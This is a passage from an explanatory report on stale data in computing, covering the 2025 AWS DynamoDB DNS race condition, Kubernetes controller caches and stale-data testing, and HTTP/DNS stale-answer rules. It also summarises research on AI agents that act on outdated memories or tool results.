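3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one.
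6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. All the endpoint's addresses disappeared with it, leaving an empty record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so operators had to repair it by hand.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a state and acting on it. Computer security specialists call it time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. The delayed Enactor was relying on a stored fact with no time limit, namely that its plan was newer. AWS doesn't say how long the delay was.

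| Time (PDT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48, 19 October | The record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB in the region start to fail |
| 00:38, 20 October | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS state as the source |
| 01:15 | Temporary measures let some internal services connect |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 02:40 | Customers can connect again |
| 05:28 | The software that manages Amazon's physical servers regains control of all of them |
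| 13:50 | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |
| 14:20 | The disruption ends |

The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that the outage lasted 15 hours in total and that thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or ran poorly.

#### Why the recovery was slow

After the repair, DynamoDB's customers had to wait up to 15 minutes for the bad DNS records in their systems' caches to expire before they could connect. Customers with replicas of their tables in other regions could use those during the outage, but the replicas fell behind the originals and didn't fully catch up until 02:32. An application that switched to a replica may therefore have read old data.

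Amazon's ability to start new virtual servers took much longer to recover. The software that manages its physical servers holds a lease on each one, a record that expires unless the software completes a check of the server every few minutes. The lease works like a validity limit. When it expires, Amazon automatically stops placing new virtual servers on that machine, because the machine's recorded state may be wrong.

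These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired steadily during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but from 04:14 they limited incoming work and restarted the management machines, which cleared the queues. Letting a lease expire is a sound response to one unreachable server, but the designers also needed a way to recover from thousands of expiries at once.

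### Making the check part of the write

The Enactor's logic, much simplified, was:

```
apply(plan):
    if plan.version <= last_applied_version:
        stop
    for each endpoint:
        retry until successful:
            write(endpoint, plan)
```

Moving the check inside the loop, just before each write, would shorten the check-to-use gap but not close it, because a delay can still fall between the two lines. The general remedy is to let the store that receives the write do the comparison:

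```
write(endpoint, plan):
    in one indivisible step:
        if plan.version <= endpoint.version:
            reject the write
        otherwise:
            endpoint.addresses = plan.addresses
            endpoint.version   = plan.version
```

"Indivisible" means that no other write can take effect between the comparison and the change. Route 53 already replaced each endpoint's plan in a single transaction, so two Enactors couldn't leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. Judging by AWS's description, the transaction didn't compare the plans' ages.

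Suppose the delayed Enactor holds plan 100 and the second Enactor has applied plan 110 everywhere (the numbers are invented). When the delayed Enactor tries to apply its plan to the regional endpoint, the store compares 100 with 110 and rejects the write, however long ago the Enactor made its own check. The clean-up then deletes plan 100, which no endpoint is using, so customers notice nothing.

The rule would have prevented this outage, but it leaves other weaknesses. The clean-up chose plans by age and evidently didn't make sure they were no longer in use, so any other fault that put an old plan into service could have led to the same deletion. Checking for use first would help only if the check and the deletion were one indivisible step. The automation still couldn't have recovered from a missing plan. Version numbers also show only the order of the plans, so if the Planner had used hour-old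 information about the load balancers, its plan would still have had the highest number and the store would have accepted it.

A separate check on what each write contains could catch some of these cases, for example by refusing any change that would leave a major endpoint with no addresses.

#### What Amazon changed

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans before turning the two systems back on, but did not describe the fix or the protections. It also promised better tests of lease recovery and a limit on how much capacity a single network load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

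That last change responds to another delay on the same day. The health checks tested new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived, so the results alternated between failure and success, and the system repeatedly took healthy equipment out of service. A limit on removals reduces the harm that wrong results can do, but it doesn't make the health checks more accurate.

### How Kubernetes controllers act on old caches

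Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It relies on reconciliation throughout. Each of its control programs, called controllers, manages one kind of object, such as a database installation or a set of identical pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. A database called etcd holds the authoritative record of every object, and controllers access it through an API server.

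A Kubernetes controller normally reads from a cache in its own memory rather than from the API server. According to Kubernetes' *How the controller-runtime Cache Actually Works* (2026), it first loads a snapshot of the objects it needs and then receives a stream of changes. Without this cache, hundreds of reads per second from each controller would overload the API server. Writes go directly to the API server, and the cache reflects them only when the changes come back through the stream. If a controller raises the number of copies of a program from three to five and immediately reads the value, it may still get three. The lag is usually milliseconds but has no guaranteed upper bound.

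Kubernetes gives each object a version that changes with every write. An update normally includes the version that the controller read. If the stored version is different, the API server rejects the update as a conflict.

This check requires the versions to be equal, while the rule for DNS plans requires the new version to be higher. If the delayed Enactor had retried after a conflict by fetching the current version number and resending its old plan, an equality check would have accepted the plan. A program that retries after a conflict therefore has to make its decision again from current data.

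A version check protects only the object that the controller is updating. Suppose a simple controller should maintain three pods and has just created the third, but its cache still shows two. It creates a fourth, and the version check doesn't prevent this because a new pod has no earlier version to conflict with.

The controller could query the API server directly before acting. The API server also has a cache, so when it receives a request for up-to-date data, it checks with etcd how current that cache is and waits until the cache is fresh enough before answering (Kubernetes, 2024). But another program may change the object before the controller uses the answer, so Kubernetes warns developers that a live read doesn't prevent this kind of error.

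#### Testing with deliberately old data

*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes Sieve, a tool that looks for such errors. A large cluster may have several API servers, and some can be behind the others. A controller that reconnects to one that is behind reads a state it has already handled, which the researchers call time travel.

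Sieve deliberately exposes a controller to stale data. It first runs the controller normally and records what it does. It then looks for a notification that led the controller to delete something, and a later change that repeating the deletion would undo. In the test run, Sieve freezes one API server after that notification, waits for the later change, and reconnects the controller to the frozen server.

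In a test of a controller for the MongoDB database, researchers shut down a database and created another with the same name. The testing tool Sieve then sent the controller the old data marking the first database for shutdown. The controller identified databases by name, so it deleted the new database's pods and storage. Kubernetes gives every object a unique ID, which would have distinguished the two databases.

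Sieve found 46 new bugs across ten popular controllers. Stale states triggered 19 of them, in nine of the ten controllers. The rest involved crashes halfway through an update, missed changes, and faults that Sieve found indirectly. Developers had confirmed 35 of the 46 and fixed 22 by publication.

Searching the logs for errors revealed only five of the 46 bugs, so most were silent failures. Sieve found the others by comparing each test with the normal run, including how often the controller created and deleted each object. One controller deleted a database's front-end proxy and recreated it after the stale period ended. The final state was correct, but customers would have lost service in between. Eight of Sieve's 227 test failures were false alarms.

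Sieve forces the stale state to occur, so these figures don't measure how often the bugs cause trouble in practice. They may undercount the bugs, because the stale-state tests covered only deletions and would have missed a controller that creates a fourth pod. The controllers were mature and had extensive tests, so a result of nine out of ten is fairly strong evidence that developers overlook staleness.

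A more thorough remedy is to prove mathematically that a controller behaves correctly. Sun (2025), in a dissertation that includes Sieve, argues that existing controllers will still need testing until replacements with such proofs are available.

#### Making the lag visible

Until recently, cluster operators couldn't see how old a controller's cache was. *KEP-5647* (October 2025), a Kubernetes design proposal, states that changes can take seconds or even minutes to reach a controller, and that operators cannot tell a normal delay from a controller that is dangerously out of date.

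Kubernetes version 1.36 added a safeguard to four controllers that manage pods (Kubernetes, 2026). After each write, the controller records the version of the object it wrote. Before it works on the same item again, it checks whether its cache has reached that version. If not, it skips the item and tries again later. This would prevent the fourth pod in the example above. A new counter shows how often each controller skips work for this reason, and another metric gives the latest version in each cache, which operators can compare with the API server's.

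Kubernetes version 1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026), extended the safeguard to the controller that adjusts the number of pods to match demand. It also added a stricter safeguard for urgent decisions. Each machine in a cluster regularly renews a lease to show that it is working, and a controller with an old cache may miss the renewals and treat a healthy machine as failed. The controller now reads the lease directly before taking disruptive action. If its cache is behind, it waits for the cache to catch up.

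A live read can't prevent every race, but it is useful for leases. A lease lasts much longer than the read takes, so an answer a few milliseconds old is well within its validity limit. A decision to overwrite a DNS plan can become wrong in those few milliseconds, because a single newer write invalidates it.

The safeguard checks only that the cache includes the controller's own writes, so a cache can pass and still lack a change that someone else made a minute ago. An optional monitor covers part of this gap by checking each cache against the API server every five seconds, but it only reports how far behind the cache is. The controller also keeps its record of past writes in memory, and the Kubernetes project acknowledges that restarts need further work. The project's main concern is the opposite error, in which a controller skips an item forever because it wrongly treats its cache as out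 of date.

### Serving old answers on purpose

Web and DNS caches sometimes deliberately return expired data because an old answer may be more useful than an error. Internet standards documents, called RFCs, define how a cache can signal that an answer is expired.

#### Web pages

A web server can attach a lifetime to a page, for example 600 seconds. RFC 9111, the 2022 standard for web caching, defines an Age header, which gives the estimated number of seconds since the original server generated the page or last confirmed that it was still current. Each cache adds the time it has held the page. If one cache holds it for 200 seconds and passes it to another, which holds it for 150, the reader's browser receives an age of at least 350 and can calculate that at most 250 seconds remain. The age is therefore preserved through a chain of caches, unlike the timestamps in some of the industrial converters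 described earlier.

The Age header, like the age on a cockpit weather image, doesn't count from the time of the measurement, so a page that a server builds now from an hour-old tank reading has an age of zero. A missing Age header also doesn't prove that the page came directly from the original server.

A cache may still serve a page after its lifetime ends if the cache has lost its connection to the server, or if the server or the reader's software has allowed it. A server can allow old copies while the cache fetches a new one or when the server returns errors, or forbid them altogether.

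An older version of the standard had an explicit marker for stale responses, a Warning header with the code 110, "Response is Stale". RFC 9111 retired the header because few systems generated it or displayed it to users, and because software could get the same information from other headers such as Age. This is a reasonable simplification, but the receiving program now has to compare the response's age with its lifetime, and if it doesn't, nothing else in the response marks it as stale.

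#### DNS records

A DNS record also has a lifetime, after which a resolver (the server that looks up names for its users) should fetch it again. RFC 8767, from 2020, lets a resolver keep using an expired record when it can't get a new one. It suggests giving users the old record if a lookup hasn't succeeded within 1.8 seconds, and capping how long expired records are kept at one to three days.

The DNS resolver should give the expired record a new lifetime, with 30 seconds recommended, so that clients soon ask again. As a result, an address that expired yesterday looks the same as one with 30 seconds left. Under RFC 8914, published in 2020, a resolver can distinguish the expired address by adding error code 3, "Stale Answer", to its response.

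The code is optional, and it probably reaches few of the programs that use the address, because most programs look up names through an operating system function that returns only the addresses. It is more useful to engineers investigating a fault with tools that display the full answer.

Stale DNS records would probably not have helped DynamoDB's customers during the October 2025 outage. RFC 8767 lets a resolver use expired records when it can't obtain a valid answer. If Route 53 was still responding normally, as AWS's account suggests, its answer was valid but contained no addresses. A resolver has to accept such an answer and discard the old addresses, most of which presumably still worked.

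## Do AI agents notice when their stored memories are out of date?

AI agents often don't notice that their stored memories are out of date, even when they have the newer information. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as search, files or a browser and acting on what they return. Many agents have a long-term memory that stores facts from earlier sessions for reuse, much like a cache in cloud software. But unlike a DNS record, which comes with a set lifetime, a stored sentence such as "the user cycles to work" has no natural expiry date, and the information that shows it is no longer true may not mention cycling.

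### How an agent's memory works

The language model keeps nothing between sessions, so separate software stores its memories. After a conversation, this software saves passages of the text, or short facts that a language model extracts from it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the few records that match best and copies them into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

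Some systems match records by the words they share with the request. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained program assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the match between a request q and a record m is

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

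The formula doesn't include whether a record is still true, so the old and new versions of a fact both score highly because they are about the same subject. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested several search methods on a store in which most facts had changed at least once. Methods that accounted for who was taking part in the conversation, but not for whether a record was still valid, put an outdated value into the prompt for 78% to 80% of requests.

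### A remark that overturns a fact without mentioning it

An obsolete record can even match better than the remark that overturned it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day. Months later the user says, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday," and then asks for help planning a commute. Suppose the store holds three relevant records (the scores are invented):

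| Record | Age | Similarity to the request | Similarity × recency weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles to work every day | 90 days | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Gets motion sickness on buses | 365 days | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| Broke a leg playing basketball | 1 day | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the cycling record first and the broken-leg record last. If the prompt has room for only two records, the model doesn't receive the broken-leg record, which matters most.

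The last column halves each score for every 30 days of age. This ranks the broken leg first, but it ranks the motion sickness too low, since that record is still true and would matter to anyone planning a bus journey. If the user had last mentioned cycling a week ago, that record would score 0.61 and again rank above the injury. The cycling record is stale because of an event, not because of its age, so no recency weight will work for every record. Even a correct date may not help if the model can't determine how much time has passed between messages.

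Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and distinguish two types. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, such as the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines a different one, and the assistant needs general knowledge to connect them.

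### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues built a test from 400 implicit conflicts. A language model wrote each pair of remarks, another check by a language model rejected unsuitable pairs, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers then placed the two remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They asked three questions about each conflict, 1,200 in all:

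- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still commutes by bike.
- A false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". A correct answer rejects the assumption.
- A practical request mentions neither remark but depends on the current situation, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

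A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. Each pair of percentages below lists the result for co-referential conflicts first and propagated conflicts second.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
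| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Four other models scored between 2.6% and 14.6%. Models without a memory system received the conversation history directly, so their failures did not come from searching a memory store.

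The false-premise results are the most worrying because people's requests often assume that outdated facts are still true. Gemini-3.1-pro recognized 92% of the outdated facts in co-referential conflicts when asked directly, but rejected such facts only 30% of the time when the question assumed they were true. The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, and a sensible assistant might ask which is true.

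#### Why finding the new remark wasn't enough

LightMem is one of five existing memory systems in the test, all of which used GPT-4o-mini. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone. (That comparison favours the model alone, because the researchers shortened its history to fit, removing only unrelated conversations.)

For direct and false-premise questions, LightMem included the new remark among its 20 retrieved records 77.5% of the time, but the old remark ranked first in more than 84% of cases. Even when the new remark was retrieved, the model gave wrong answers to 56% of direct questions, 79% of practical requests and 99% of false-premise questions.

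The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It looked up the three closest existing records, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. But it classified only 3.3% of those outdated records as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store with equal status.

#### Deciding when the memory is written

CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, makes that decision before anyone asks a question:

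1. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation from each new conversation.
2. It collects older records that the change might affect, including records in related areas. A health problem, for example, prompts a check of the user's routines.
3. A language model decides whether each record still holds, is stale, needs replacing, or has become uncertain.
4. When a request arrives, the system treats only active records as current. If a fact has become uncertain and there is no replacement, it blocks the old value instead of falling back on it.

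This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to direct and false-premise questions. It still did worse on practical requests than Gemini-3.1-pro with the full history. Marking a record correctly therefore doesn't ensure that the model takes the marking into account when it plans.

STALE also doesn't measure how often CUPMem would retire a memory that is still accurate, because every scenario contains a real conflict. An assistant that discarded its record of a user's commute every time the user caught a cold might still score well.

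### How an old value displaces a new one

In a controlled experiment, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm an obsolete statement does when it is in the prompt alongside its replacement. Their paper, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used MemoryAgentBench, a public test made of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For 74 questions, they gave a model the newest statement and three unrelated ones. They then swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version and asked again. The prompt explained the numbering rule both times.

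Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered all 74 questions correctly before the swap and 33 after it. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 correct answers to 65. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

Age alone may not explain the drop. The test's updates are invented, and its obsolete statements often match common knowledge. For example, one obsolete statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and its update names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with unfamiliar names.

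#### Memory in agents that take actions

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether agents act on what they remember in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user might agree on a refund amount with the agent in one session, revise it in a later session, and ask for the refund in a third without repeating the figure. The agent succeeded only if it made the right change in the simulated system.

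The table gives the success rates in the pilot for facts that had changed, as a range across the three kinds of work.

| Memory | What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the current session | 0% |
| Full replay | Every earlier conversation, in order | 95–100% |
| Retrieval | The earlier passages that best match the request | 35–70% |
| Summary | A summary that a language model rewrites after each session | 70–100% |
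| Fact store | Extracted facts, with new values overwriting old ones | 75–100% |
| Hybrid | The fact store plus retrieval | 50–80% |

The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone in all three kinds of work because its retrieval half returned old values that the fact store had overwritten.

With retrieval, the latest value was in the agent's prompt in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Old and new values appeared side by side in these episodes, with nothing to indicate which was newer. The agent sometimes picked the old one, averaged the two, or asked for clarification. The scoring software could miss a correct value that the agent had reformatted, so the true number is probably a little above 30.

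Mishra and Mishra also deliberately corrupted the memories in customer support. When 30% of the records were stale, the hybrid's success rate fell by 25 percentage points. The fact store's success rate fell by 20 points, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

All of these figures come from a pilot with one small model, gpt-4.1-mini. The pilot covered 9,940 episodes, but each combination of work, difficulty and memory had only ten groups of five episodes. A simple 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 55 is about 41% to 68%. I would rely more on the ordering of the memory types than on any single percentage, especially because a later round with three models and 13,500 episodes produced a similar ordering. In that round, success with retrieval ranged from 30% to 95% depending on the model and the work, while the fact store stayed at 70%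 or above.

An agent may also have a good reason not to act on a remembered value. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the updated refund amounts correctly but declined to pay some of them. It pointed out that the only evidence for the change was its own messages repeating the user's claim, and it asked for a supervisor's confirmation. A test that counts only completed refunds scores these refusals as failures, though a shop might prefer them.

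### Tracking which memories depend on which

Overwriting a fact doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. If an agent stored "Hotel X has rooms on 10 January", it may also have stored a recommendation of the hotel and a travel plan built around it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose recording the links between such records. When the agent learns that the hotel has sold out, their system marks the availability record as superseded, then follows the links to mark the recommendation as needing verification and keep the plan only as history. A record about another hotel stays active, however similar its wording, because no link connects it to the change.

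The idea dates back to at least 1979, when Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system" that recorded the justification for each belief and withdrew the belief when its justification failed. Doyle's system worked with formal statements, whereas PACMI uses a language model to judge whether a new sentence updates an old one.

On a test of 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of that advantage probably came from a separate check of whether each question assumed something outdated. When Wang and colleagues removed this check and its correction prompt, accuracy fell to 83%. When they turned off only the step that follows the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

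The test was too small for following links to make much difference, because each case had six old memories and the prompt held five records, so the model usually saw both the new evidence and the affected memories. The people who built the test also supplied the links. In a real conversation, people rarely state that cycling to work depends on having two healthy legs, and an agent can't follow a link it hasn't stored. CUPMem tries to avoid this problem by searching related areas of a user's life, which is less precise but doesn't need a link for every pair of facts.

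One of the alternatives in the test overwrote outdated memories. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had lost the earlier values. A system should therefore keep old records and mark them as superseded.

### Letting the newest value win

A simpler remedy takes the decision away from the language model. Each fact gets a key that names its subject and property, such as "Alex Chen, stand-up meeting time". If a value became active at time a and a new value with the same key arrives at time u, the store records

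old value: active from a until u

new value: active from u onwards

Deng and Sinchaisri tested a rule that allows at most one active value per key and gives the agent only active values. In their test of 1,200 requests, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value without the rule, and none did when the rule was used with correct keys.

The rule depends on those keys, and two kinds of error can undermine it:

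- If a new meeting time gets a different key from the old one, both stay active. When this happened to 20% of updates, 37% of prompts contained a stale value.
- If the time of a different meeting gets the stand-up's key, it closes the correct value. When this happened to 20% of updates, 22.5% of requests lost their current value.

The second error is harder to notice because nothing in the prompt shows that a fact is missing. It also explains why a simple hand-written program produced clean prompts more often than language models did, even though it gave only 81% of updates a matching key, compared with at least 98% for the models. A clean prompt contains the current value and no value that is outdated or about the wrong person. The program's prompts were clean 78% of the time, and the models' 56% to 64%. The program missed many updates but never filed one under the wrong property, while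 each model misfiled between 13 and 93 messages.

The keys are much harder to assign in ordinary conversations. Deng and Sinchaisri tested the methods on 32 questions from LongMemEval, a public set of long chats, without supplying a list of possible properties. No method gave the old and new statements the same key for more than two questions, so the rule rarely took effect.

#### Is the rule better than the model's judgement?

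In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) measured how much accuracy improves when code chooses the newest stored statement, and how much comes from listing the relevant statements first. Given ten retrieved statements from MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini answered 67% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 78% when the model first listed every statement that matched the question and code then chose the newest. It was 76% when the model itself chose from the same kind of list, so most of the improvement came from making the list and very little from using code to choose.

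On 45 LongMemEval questions, the list and rule together got 26 right and the ordinary method got 29, which is not a significant difference. One question was about the user's previous status, which a rule that always returns the newest value can't provide. A fixed rule is still easier to test and audit because it always returns the same value from the same list.

Scores on MemoryAgentBench should be read with care because its answer key doesn't always follow the test's own rule that the newest statement wins. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that applied this rule, and it answered 80% of the conflict questions correctly. For 67 of the others, the rule could not produce the official answer. For example, a later statement replaces New Delhi with Grosseto as the capital of India, but the official answer is still New Delhi. Two language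 models scored 10% and 12% on those 67 questions, so part of what looks like poor memory is a fault in the answer key. Such questions make up a third of the hardest group, which combines several facts from the longest history.

#### When the newest value is wrong

A later statement should not always replace an earlier one. For example, if a manager sets a spending limit and a colleague later mentions a different figure, the manager's figure should probably stand. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) argues that ordering facts by time fails in such cases unless the system also records who has authority, but it does not support this claim with measurements.

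Sometimes stored memories conflict and nothing in the store shows which is right. *MoM* (2026) describes a test of this with two reports that gave different locations for the same object. A "newest wins" store returned one location with confidence and was right half the time. A store that recorded the disagreement flagged it every time. Once a later check settled which report was right, it answered correctly 97.9% of the time. Searching for opposing words is a poor way to find such conflicts. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), it detected only 18% of the memory collections that contained one.

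Dependency tracking needs links between facts, and fixed rules need consistent keys, but ordinary conversation rarely supplies either. Structured records, such as orders or server settings, already have keys, so treating the newest record as current is a good default. For remarks about a user's life, a language model will have to judge what has changed. I think it should do this when the new memory is written, mark the old record as outdated, and be able to mark a fact as uncertain.

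The agent also has to receive the mark that a fact is out of date. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a deployed memory system that marks old facts as invalid when it stores new ones but ignores those marks when it searches. Ranking the unmarked facts first required no extra language model calls, and in one test it raised the system's score for returning the current fact first from 0.18 to 0.64. The Royal Majesty's autopilot failed in the same way, because it received status bits that nobody had programmed it to read.

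### The outdated wiki at Amazon

An agent can also get old information from a document nobody has updated. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that this had contributed to a problem with its retail website. Amazon's account differs from the one in the press.

In an account disputing a Financial Times report, Amazon said that one of several recent incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that it had updated its internal guidance.

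*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on the Financial Times and CNBC, gives AI a larger role. It reports four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. CNBC reported that a senior vice president had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

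Both accounts report that outdated information played a part in one incident, but neither establishes that this incident was the six-hour failure. They omit how old the wiki page was, whether the tool displayed a date, and what the advice was. Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of its AI tools, but the deleted phrase doesn't prove that AI caused the other incidents.

The engineer carried out the action, rather than an agent acting alone on a stale memory. The engineer was more like an operator reading a display that doesn't show how old its data is. Someone who opens an old wiki page may see when a colleague last edited it, or recognize the name of a system that no longer exists. The engineer loses those clues if an AI tool turns the page into a fluent recommendation and leaves out the date. The tool could restore some of them by citing the page and its last edit date next to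 the advice.

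## When do AI agents reuse old tool results instead of checking again?

An AI agent can misjudge the age of information even when it fetched that information itself. When an agent calls a tool, for example to look up a hotel's available rooms, the software around the model adds the result to the prompt, where it stays as the conversation continues. If the user returns three hours later and asks for one of those rooms, the model receives the same text it would have received after three seconds. The order of the messages shows which came first, but not how much time passed between them.

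An agent without this information may trust the old result and offer a room that somebody else has since booked, or it may repeat a call whose answer can't have changed, such as a lookup of the Earth's radius. Checking everything again would waste time and money on needless calls.

### The TicToc test

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) measured both errors with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. GPT-4o wrote most of the conversations from human examples, and the researchers checked those they kept.

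Each conversation has three versions that differ in the pause before the last question. The average pause depends on how fast the subject changes:

| Subject | Example | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | An airline's baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes from time to time | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
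| Changes quickly | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the annotators clearly favoured one action, so the test leaves out the cases that people found hard. Because the conversations are invented, the labels record people's preferences and can't be checked against a real hotel.

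The score averages two success rates:

score = ½ × (share of wanted checks that the agent made + share of unwanted checks that it avoided)

An agent that always checks, never checks, or decides by coin toss scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%.

#### What timestamps, prompts and training added

Cheng and colleagues then put a timestamp on every message. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time directly, so the models didn't have to calculate it, made little or no further difference.

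With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a check. Suppose a model makes 30% of the wanted checks and 20% of the unwanted ones. Its score is 55%, the average of the 30% of wanted checks it made and the 80% of unwanted checks it skipped. If timestamps raise the two rates to 50% and 40%, the model reuses fewer old results but makes twice as many needless calls, and its score is still 55%.

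The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were similar. They may have been using the number of messages as a rough substitute for time. The Qwen3 models' reasoning supports this, because fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp and at most 16% contained any word about time. In 61% of its needless calls, one small model reasoned that it should answer directly and then called the tool anyway. The larger models rarely did this.

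A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 50 scenarios worked much better. All five open models trained this way improved greatly on 26 scenarios they hadn't seen. The new scenarios used the same ranges of pauses, however, so the models may partly have learned the conventions of the test.

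#### Evidence from newer agents

The strongest models in TicToc date from 2025, and newer tests measure related abilities. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) studied users who resumed a service conversation after the date of a planned event. In 116 of 346 such cases, the agent noted in its reasoning that the date had passed but still recommended the old plan in its answer.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) invalidated some commands that had previously worked and counted how often agents still tried them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. A memory store more than halved Gemini's count but raised that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76. An agent that tries an invalid command probably gets an error showing that something has changed, but it gets no such sign when a price in its prompt is out of date.

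In *Words to World* (2026), agents had to act at the right time in a simulated smart home, for example by measuring conditions again after running a device. Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 8. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the two, but both failed often.

### Giving a model the elapsed time directly

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, fed the elapsed time into a model's internal calculations instead of its text. Their method has three steps:

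1. An outside clock supplies τ, the number of seconds since an event such as the last tool call.
2. A fixed formula turns τ into 31 numbers: the sine and cosine of τ/T for 15 values of T, from 2 seconds to a week, plus log(1 + τ).
3. Small trained layers use these numbers to adjust the model's internal values h, replacing them with h + α(γh + β). Here γ and β depend on τ, and α is a learned setting for the strength of the adjustment.

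The researchers trained 0.3% of the system's parameters and left the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unchanged. In a typical task, the prompt gives the lifetime of a cached result and the model chooses an action, such as reusing or refreshing it. Other tasks involve deadlines, background jobs and idle sessions.

| Model | Elapsed time it received | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the internal signal | True time | 93.1% |
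| Trained with the internal signal | Zero | 55.1% |
| Trained with the internal signal | Time from another example | 33.2% |
| Trained with timestamps in the prompt | True time | 98.9% |
| Untrained | None | 37.3% |
| Untrained | True time in the prompt | 37.4% |

The model used the internal signal. When the substituted time made a different action appropriate and that action was among the options, the model chose it about nine times in ten. A faulty clock would therefore lead it to act wrongly without warning.

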